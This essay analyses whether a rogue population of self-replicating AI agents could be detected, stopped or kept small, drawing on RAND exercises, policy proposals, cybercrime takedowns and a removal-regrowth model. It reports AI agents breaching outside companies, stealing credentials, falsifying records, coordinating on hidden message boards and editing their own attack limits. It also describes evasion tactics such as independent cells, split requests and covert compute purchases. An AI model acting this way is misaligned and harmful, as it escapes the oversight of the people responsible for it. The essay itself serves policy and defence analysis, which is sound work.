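If a rogue AI population appeared, governments would probably have to act before they knew what it was. In the spring of 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, rehearsed this in a two-hour exercise, run four times, in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

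In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies couldn't tell who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals.

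The response that participants preferred depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could make the right response impossible a week later.

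Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could do this selectively, because it didn't know which systems were most at risk and would need help from the companies that made them, some of which were abroad. Some participants wanted physical off switches, because an attacker who controlled a machine's software might also control a software-based off switch.

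Many of the 50 participants (33 analysts and 17 current or former officials) thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. The designers chose how far the agents had spread, so this judgement doesn't show how hard a smaller outbreak would be to stop.

The exercise also made attribution easier than it might be in a real incident by giving participants a confirmed answer after a week. The companies in the Hugging Face case had an answer about a week after the attack stopped, but only because the agents' developer came forward. Until then, Hugging Face could not tell whether it was dealing with a deliberate attack or an accident, a distinction that RAND's participants also wanted to make.

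### Electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and specialised AI

Michael Vermeer, one of the exercise's four authors, weighed the advantages and drawbacks of three more drastic measures in a separate RAND paper of November 2025. These were an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue one.

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground can produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics across a whole region. Responders would not need to know which machines the AI was using, but for the same reason the pulse would also damage power grids, hospitals and the computers they needed. Copies of the AI on other continents would be unaffected, so a worldwide attempt would require many detonations, some over countries that had not agreed. A country that saw a nuclear weapon go off overhead might also mistake it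 for an attack, which raises again the attribution problem from RAND's exercise.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. It would keep copies of the AI from coordinating, spreading to new machines or paying for the ones they rented. But the internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, so no one can switch it all off from one place. Some governments have cut off their own countries, but a worldwide shutdown would need most governments to act together. A copy already on a powered machine could also keep running offline and resume its activity when the connection returned. The shutdown would therefore only give people time to find and clean the infected machines, and they would have to do this while their own communications and payments were failing.

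Specialised AI could search networks for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. This is the least destructive of the three options. There is some evidence that AI helps with the searching. Perplexity's software was the first to flag the attack on its systems, and Hugging Face used AI to complete an attack reconstruction in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model because commercial models would not process the attack data.

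But both companies were defending their own networks. A worldwide search would involve entering machines whose owners hadn't given permission or couldn't be reached. A defensive AI that spread by itself might also get out of control, so its makers would have to show beforehand that they could stop it.

### What RAND, IST and Apollo Research recommend

Most proposals aim to act before such measures are needed. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no shared definition of loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. OpenAI's handling of the alert on 27 June 2026 illustrates this. Staff had found agents using an improvised message board, and whoever was on call had to decide whether that was serious enough to stop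 the test.

They recommend that AI developers write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare containment measures that work quickly. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting, protect whistleblowers, and share information on who is using large amounts of compute. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

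Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts would watch for seven indicators, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and assign a warning level from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the indicators have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 covers cases with measurable harm, evidence of strategic concealment, or three or more indicators at once.

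The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it harmed an outside company, and agents acquired credentials without permission and falsified records, which suggests level 4. A government that had tied its emergency plan to these levels would have had to decide during the incident which level applied.

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, grades incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. Its paper *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The 2026 incidents seem to be deviations, although the companies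 might not have contained them so easily if the models had been running elsewhere.

The main advice from Stix and colleagues is to give an AI system only the tools and permissions that a task requires. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to one internal server, which the agents used to build their first message board. Stix and colleagues also recommend close monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products, which it had switched off for the test, would have detected the attack on Hugging Face.

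These recommendations mostly concern AI that still has an owner. Limits on permissions do nothing about a copy that has already escaped, and a developer's containment plan covers only the developer's own machines. The proposals on compute, information sharing and emergency planning by governments are more useful against an independent population.

### Incident reporting and identity checks

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare access would not have qualified on that ground. A separate provision covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. All these reports go to the state, not to the organisation whose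 systems the agent entered.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the accompanying code of practice treats loss of control as a risk they should assess and reduce. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. In India, CERT-In learned of its cases because developers reported them voluntarily. All of these arrangements depend on a developer knowing what its agents have done, and nobody would know that about a population running on stolen or rented machines.

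Cloud companies might notice such a population first, because it would need processors to run on. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. A year later this was still a proposal. Banks have long had to make similar checks. The checks would give investigators a name, or at least a false document, to start from.

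The proposal covered foreign customers of American companies and their resellers, so an agent could rent from a provider elsewhere or through an accomplice who passed the check. Bulletproof hosts would have little reason to comply. Identity checks also work only when somebody opens an account. The agent that attacked Perplexity was trying to steal access to existing accounts. If it had succeeded, it would have looked to the cloud company like a customer who had already passed the check.

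## Would a visible rogue AI population be a contained one?

The hopeful view of a rogue AI population depends on three premises:

1. People would detect any population large enough to be dangerous.
2. Authorities would try to stop whatever they detected and judged dangerous.
3. Their efforts would end the population or hold it below the dangerous size.

If all three are true, a dangerous population could last only as long as the response took. The argument doesn't require anyone to find every small group of agents. This matters because most of the organisations that AI agents entered in 2026 noticed nothing.

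The first premise, that a large rogue AI population would be visible, is the easiest to grant. It would need a lot of processors, and somebody would be either paying for them or losing the use of them. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 forum post about AI agents that spread by hacking, points out that these agents use so much processing power and network traffic that the owners of infected machines ought to notice. It adds that the agents could work at off-peak hours and limit their usage, but would then spread more slowly.

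Even if a rogue AI population were visible, investigators could know that it exists, and roughly how big it is, without having the address of a single machine it runs on. Similarly, anyone can read a ransomware group's leak site, but police may still need years to find the server behind it.

### Would authorities try to stop it?

Authorities have tried to stop only some of the cybercriminals they knew about. Police can't take on a hundred ransomware brands at once, so they choose which to pursue. Telegram left the Xinbi marketplace open for more than a year although its main customers were scammers. Governments in the countries where criminals live often don't see them as a danger, because the victims are abroad. The longer an illegal business lasts, the more people depend on its money. According to Tech Policy Press' *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds*, the UN's human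 rights office reported in 2026 that Southeast Asia's scam compounds were "still in place" despite growing attention, and arguably more "intertwined within the political economies" of the region.

The second premise also depends on somebody judging the population dangerous in time. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board and let the test continue. A rogue population might look even more innocent, because one that rents servers, sells programming work and pays its bills looks much like a small company.

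A forum post, *How do you shut down an escaped model?*, asks whether Amazon's administrators would believe you if you called to say that an escaped model was running on their cloud, whether they would have a legal right to shut it down, and what would happen if the account's owner was cooperating with the AI. The author believes that it isn't technically illegal for a rogue AI to run there, but this is a layman's opinion and doesn't settle the law in any country. Amazon could probably rely on its terms of service to shut the model down anyway, but a company earning money from the account may want more proof than a phone call.

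Alvin Ånestrand's "Rogue Replication Timeline", a fictional alternative to *AI 2027* that branches off in mid-2026, imagines a response of this kind. Governments assemble teams to track the agents and go after the most harmful ones first. They can't remove all of them without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. Cloud companies fight strict identity checks because rogue agents are good customers, and some countries welcome the extra labour. The story isn't evidence that any of this would happen, since its author chose the assumptions, but it coherently describes how governments could work hard against rogue AI and still leave most of it running.

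We have more reason to expect a strong response to rogue AI than to another ransomware brand. Software that copies itself and belongs to nobody would frighten people who have got used to data breaches. Participants in RAND's exercise treated rogue AI as an emergency that might require the United States to work with China. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down a whole family of research models, even though no one had been physically hurt. The second premise is therefore probably true of a population that is visibly harming people in powerful countries. It is much less certain for one that supports itself quietly, and a delayed response would give that population time to grow.

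### Would their efforts succeed?

The cybercrime record weighs against the third premise if that premise means ending the operation. Police or governments ended some operations, including REvil and the cryptocurrency platform BYEX, and perhaps KillSec, but others moved or waited.

Two crackdowns on scam compounds show how this can happen even when the compounds' locations are known. In January 2026 Cambodia announced a campaign to eradicate the industry by April. *Southeast Asia’s whack-a-mole scam economy* (Franceschini, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the authorities raided some operations while many others shut down. A compound that closes during a campaign can reopen after it. In Myanmar, the army moved into KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, in October 2025 and announced that it had closed it. PBS's *Why Southeast Asia’s online scam industry is so hard to shut down* reports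 that work continued without interruption at other centres in the country.

An operation that depends on very few suppliers can still survive if the authorities can't make those suppliers act. In November 2025 Google sued the people behind Lighthouse, a kit for building fake websites that steal people's details. The security company Silent Push had found that most of the phishing sites built with such kits were on the networks of just two hosting companies, Tencent and Alibaba. But a researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security (2025) thought the lawsuit might disrupt Lighthouse only for a while, because the business was so lucrative. He suggested that Google might achieve more by winning a default judgment and taking it to the two hosts.

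The record better supports the second half of the premise, that authorities can hold an operation below some size. Operation Cronos kept LockBit far below its old level for at least a year and a half. Still, no government set a safe level of ransomware in advance and then kept the total under it, so the kind of success the argument requires has no direct precedent. Whether authorities could do better against AI depends on how AI agents differ from criminals, which people were debating well before the incidents of 2026.

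### The 2024 debate on autonomous replication

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) called for an international treaty against AI systems that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. His reasoning was partly economic. If a processor costs $1 an hour to rent, an agent that can reliably earn more than that can pay for itself and eventually for a copy, and the number of agents grows until something else limits it. Segerie expected the number to level off, but he compared the result to an endemic virus. A single surviving copy could restart the spread, so removing nearly all of them wouldn't be enough. He did not expect the first such agents to kill everyone.

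One commenter under the post thought the threat was overrated because rogue agents would live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them and shut them down, and would have far less compute than the leading AI companies. The commenter added that the more labour a rogue population had, the easier it would be to detect and shut down. The commenter conceded that it might be hard to stop the agents from earning money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on compute.

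Hjalmar Wijk, who later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, doubted that last point. Huge numbers of suitable processors sit untracked in gaming computers and data centres around the world, and he could buy or rent them himself with minimal identity checks. Agents with money could pay people to buy processors in shops, take deliveries through go-betweens, or recruit someone to set up a fake AI company. If the United States and its allies confiscated gaming processors, the agents would need only one country with laxer rules. They could put the machines in ordinary office buildings, where a small installation wouldn't draw enough power to stand out.

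Wijk suggested that the population could evade the police by operating as dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Each would work out its own security, so a mistake that exposed one wouldn't expose the rest. He pointed to insurgencies and hacker networks, which even opponents with great resources have found very hard to eliminate.

Wijk also thought the world could limit the scale of such a population and shut it out of most of the processor supply, and that the agents' position would worsen as manufacturers handled newer chips more carefully. He would be surprised if rogue agents could compete with legitimate companies, which have far more processors, unless something held those companies back. He claimed only that AIs of roughly human ability "might be difficult to fully shut down", even if the world made a concerted effort, and not that survival would let them take over or even do significant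 damage.

The commenter and Wijk disagree less than it seems, because the commenter was mostly talking about the size of the rogue population and Wijk about eliminating it. They still disagree about how easily anyone could block purchases of compute. The evidence from cybercrime supports Wijk on small purchases, though not necessarily on large ones. Stark Industries and Aeza kept finding new companies to hold their IP addresses, and the owner of a shell company doesn't have to explain what its servers are for.

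In the same discussion, Wijk estimated what it would take to run a very large AI model, with weights of 10 terabytes, on rented machines. He assumed servers with eight H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A server therefore holds 640 gigabytes, and the model has to be spread over about 20 servers, or 160 chips. The servers have to pass along about 32 kilobytes of data for every token, the fragment of a word that a model produces at each step. An ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second could therefore carry around 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved that to be realistic and concluded that the arrangement would probably, though not obviously, work. Rogue agents might therefore not need a purpose-built supercomputer.

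But they would need many chips. If each agent produced 50 tokens a second, an illustrative figure, one such installation could serve 300 agents. A population of 100,000 would need about 330 installations and more than 50,000 chips. People sent to buy chips in shops with cash could not collect that many unnoticed. Smaller models need far less hardware, so rogue agents could be numerous or run the largest models, but would struggle to do both unobserved.

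### Why AI agents may be easier to stop than criminals

When police seize a ransomware group's servers, its programmers still know how to write ransomware. An AI agent that loses its processor stops working altogether until someone, or another agent, runs it again elsewhere, so for that one copy, a seizure has the effect of both a server takedown and an arrest.

AI agents also have no home country by default. Evil Corp's leader had Russian citizenship and a father-in-law from the security services. An agent that rents a server in Amsterdam has no such ties. Dutch police could switch it off without asking another government to extradite anyone, and the evidence would be on the same machine.

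Competition might keep the population small too. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, another forum post, argues that a lone rogue agent couldn't support itself in a market full of AI workers, because any company can start a new AI worker for less than the rogue must earn to keep running, and the rogue has no business connections. It couldn't rely on crime either, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would use their own AI agents to dominate the illegal market. If this is right, the rogue population would stay small even without any police effort. But agents run by criminals and spies would have taken its place, and they could do much of the same damage. The argument is also weaker for rogue agents that steal their compute, since they have hardly any costs to cover.

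Many agents would depend on the companies that supply their models, and these companies could refuse to serve them. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from early 2026, examines this possibility, mainly through the example of OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent keeps its personality and instructions in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. A separate AI model, usually one that a company runs on its own computers, supplies the intelligence. To copy itself, the agent only has to rent a cheap server, download OpenClaw, upload its files and start the program. Those files are less than a millionth the size of the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, which take up about a terabyte.

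An agent like this is easy to copy, but a copy can't do anything without access to a model. The post identifies several ways to shut such agents down, each with a weakness:

- Hosting companies can switch off the server, if they can find it. That gets harder if the agent avoids the open web or runs on a network of many people's computers.
- Model providers can try to recognise and refuse the agent's requests, but it can switch to another provider or split a suspicious task into requests that each look innocent.
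- Banks and card companies can block payments. Agents that use cryptocurrency may be able to move to new tokens faster than anyone can close the old ones.
- Attackers could exploit security flaws in the agent software to disable it, though its developers are fixing those flaws quickly.

In early 2026, according to the post, only the most sophisticated models could run an agent reliably for long, so the few companies offering them could together have cut off most of the population. The author expected this advantage to shrink as open-weight models improved, and thought that shutting down an agent could range from simple to very difficult, depending on its host and model.

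Model providers would have much the same power over these agents as Telegram had over Xinbi, and more reason to use it, since people would blame them for what their models did. But like hosting companies, they would lose innocent customers if they blocked everything suspicious, because a rogue agent's requests may look just like those of an ordinary customer's agent.

The post predicts that the harm will resemble that of computer viruses, with scams, spam and stolen compute that are costly but don't threaten civilisation. It recommends that hosts, model providers and financial companies plan for an outbreak now, because they may be able to stop it early, but doing so may be much harder or even impossible once the agents have spread and the fittest have survived. It cites the malware network Emotet, which was spreading again within a year of an eight-country police operation in 2021.

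### Why they may be harder to stop

Police hurt KillSec by arresting people it couldn't easily replace. Losing one copy wouldn't remove a skill from a population of AI agents, because every copy of a model has the same skills. The population could lose 99 copies out of 100 and keep all its skills and knowledge, except what the lost copies had learned and not passed on.

The provider of an open-weight model also can't shut it off. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows what this could lead to. It describes a working worm, which is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. Older worms exploited flaws that their makers had chosen beforehand. WannaCry, which hit 150 countries in 2017, relied on a single flaw, so defenders could stop it by fixing that flaw. The worm that Guan and colleagues built and tested contains an AI agent that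 examines each new machine and devises a way to break into it.

When the worm takes over a machine with enough processing power to run its model, it installs a copy of the model there. Otherwise, it sends its requests to a machine that already has one. In seven-day runs, the worm took over a little more than 60% of the test network on average. Some copies of the worm tried to edit the list of machines they were forbidden to attack, but the safeguards held. In their summary on the website CleverHans, the researchers say that each captured machine gives the worm more compute or reach. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes their warning that "no single point of control can be taken offline". Clark suggests that people may have to release their own AI agents to fight such worms, much as white blood cells fight infections. RAND considered a similar idea.

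The worm had an easier time in the experiment than it would on the internet, because the researchers had given nearly every machine a weakness and nobody was fighting back. A commenter under *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* made this point but still guessed that such a worm had a 20% chance of appearing in the wild by the end of 2026 and an 80% chance by the end of 2027. The commenter expected it to be a major hassle for badly secured organisations and not much worse than conventional attacks. The experiment still matters for the third premise, because controls on buying compute don't affect a worm that steals it, and no provider can cut the worm off. The owners of the infected machines would have to remove it, and many of them might have as little reason to look for it as the owners of the photo frames that KimWolf infected.

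Finally, AI agents without a home country might gain one. A government could tolerate agents that brought in money or attacked its rivals, as Russia has tolerated ransomware groups. Individuals might also help. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes an entrepreneur who already wants to build self-replicating agents and release them. In Ånestrand's scenario, a few million people join a movement for AI rights by 2027. The scenario may be exaggerated, but a few well-placed supporters would be enough to keep some copies of the agents running.

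### Compute limits and shutdowns in the removal model

The model of removal and regrowth for criminal services can also describe a population of AI agents. In that model, the population settles at K(1 − h/r), where K is the population ceiling, r the growth rate and h the removal rate. Denying agents compute lowers K, and shutting them down raises h.

Suppose the population would double every week if it had plenty of compute and nobody interfered. Then r is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 a week. If the average copy runs for L weeks before someone shuts it down, then h is 1/L. The table compares a ceiling of 100,000 copies with a ceiling of 10,000, which applies after governments have blocked 90% of the available compute. The numbers are invented, except for the delays of 11 days and 12 weeks, which come from the Hugging Face and Medicare cases.

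| Average time before shutdown | Population with a ceiling of 100,000 | Population with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shuts them down | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 12 weeks | 88,000 | 8,800 |
| 4 weeks | 64,000 | 6,400 |
| 11 days | 8,200 | 820 |
| 7 days | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the ceiling by 90% reduces the population by 90% whatever else happens, but it never brings the number to zero. Faster shutdowns make little difference at first and then a very large one. The population dies out if the average copy runs for less than 1/r, here about ten days, because it then makes fewer than one other copy before it stops. This limit is always 1.44 times the doubling time, so authorities would have about a day and a half to shut down the average copy if the population doubled daily, and about six weeks if it doubled monthly.

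Controls on compute can limit the size of a rogue AI population even when nobody can locate its individual agents. Eliminating the population requires speed, though, and investigators in 2026 were often slow even when the agents belonged to a company that kept full records and wanted to help.

The model leaves out at least one thing that favours the agents. It treats all copies as equally easy to find, but some of Wijk's cells would be harder to find than others. If one country sheltered 2,000 copies, the population could never fall below 2,000 however fast everyone else shut copies down, and the sheltered copies would keep reseeding the rest of the world. The two measures can also affect each other. Agents that can't buy processors may steal them, which might alert the owners and speed up shutdowns. Or they may switch to smaller models that fit on neglected machines, where no one will find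 them for months.

### Would a population that survived keep growing?

Cybercrime also doesn't support the pessimistic conclusion that a rogue population nobody can eliminate will grow out of control. Ransomware has lasted for many years, yet ransom payments have fallen since 2023 even as attacks increased. Booters returned to roughly their old level after the police seizures but did not then multiply without limit. The scam industry has expanded into new regions, but its growth still depends on finding workers, buildings and victims.

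Some of these limits would not apply to AI. A ransomware service has to find affiliates it can trust, and good programmers are scarce, whereas AI agents can copy themselves. Compute would still limit them, as would the number of people willing to pay for their work or fall for their scams. There is no reason to think these limits would match those on human criminals, and they would loosen as processors got cheaper and models more efficient.

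Another reason ransomware never grew out of hand may be that governments tolerated it only up to a point. Russia arrested members of REvil after the attack on Kaseya, China campaigned against the scam compounds on its own border, and Russian authorities arrested Aeza's founders over alleged drug sales to Russians. In each case, a state that could act decided that an operation had done too much of the wrong kind of harm. Three cases picked with hindsight can't prove a rule, and each government may have had other motives. But if the rule holds, ransomware has survived partly because its harm was limited, and its survival tells us little about how long a rogue AI population could last after doing something much worse.

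That is reassuring if the harm grows gradually enough for governments to react. Ransomware harm does grow roughly in step with the number and size of attacks, but a rogue AI population could become more dangerous without growing at all. In Ånestrand's story, a much more capable model leaks in early 2027, and most of the existing rogue agents are running it within a month. The same could happen whenever someone published a stronger open-weight model. "The dangerous size" in the first and third premises therefore falls as available models improve. A population of 50,000 might be a nuisance in March and a serious threat in April, and authorities who had settled for holding it at 50,000 would then have a limit that was far too high. Agents capable of planning might also notice what provokes a crackdown and avoid it, so their earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence of what they would do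 later.

### Gone, small or harmless?

If containment means that no rogue AIs are left running, visibility is far from enough. Known criminal operations have survived repeated attempts to end them, protected by spare servers and by states that sheltered them. Rogue AIs could be protected in similar ways, by spare copies and sheltering states. Elimination is most plausible early on, when there are few copies and all of them depend on a handful of model providers willing to cut them off. It becomes very unlikely once the agents run on open-weight models in many countries.

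Limiting the population's size is a much more reasonable hope. Both sides of the 2024 debate thought the world could do this because large amounts of compute are hard to obtain quietly, a constraint with no close parallel in ransomware. Maintaining the limit would require cloud companies to check their customers, somebody to keep shutting down copies at least as fast as new ones appeared, and every major state to refuse the agents refuge. Nobody has measured how fast such a population would grow, so the effort required is unknown.

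Containment can also mean a limit on harm, which is the sense that matters most to potential victims and the hardest to judge. Visibility helps because authorities who can't remove every agent can still go after the most harmful ones first. If the agents used small models that can run on ordinary computers, even a large population would probably do about as much harm as existing malware. But limiting the number of copies limits harm only while each copy's abilities stay roughly the same, and a rogue population could get a better model by downloading it.
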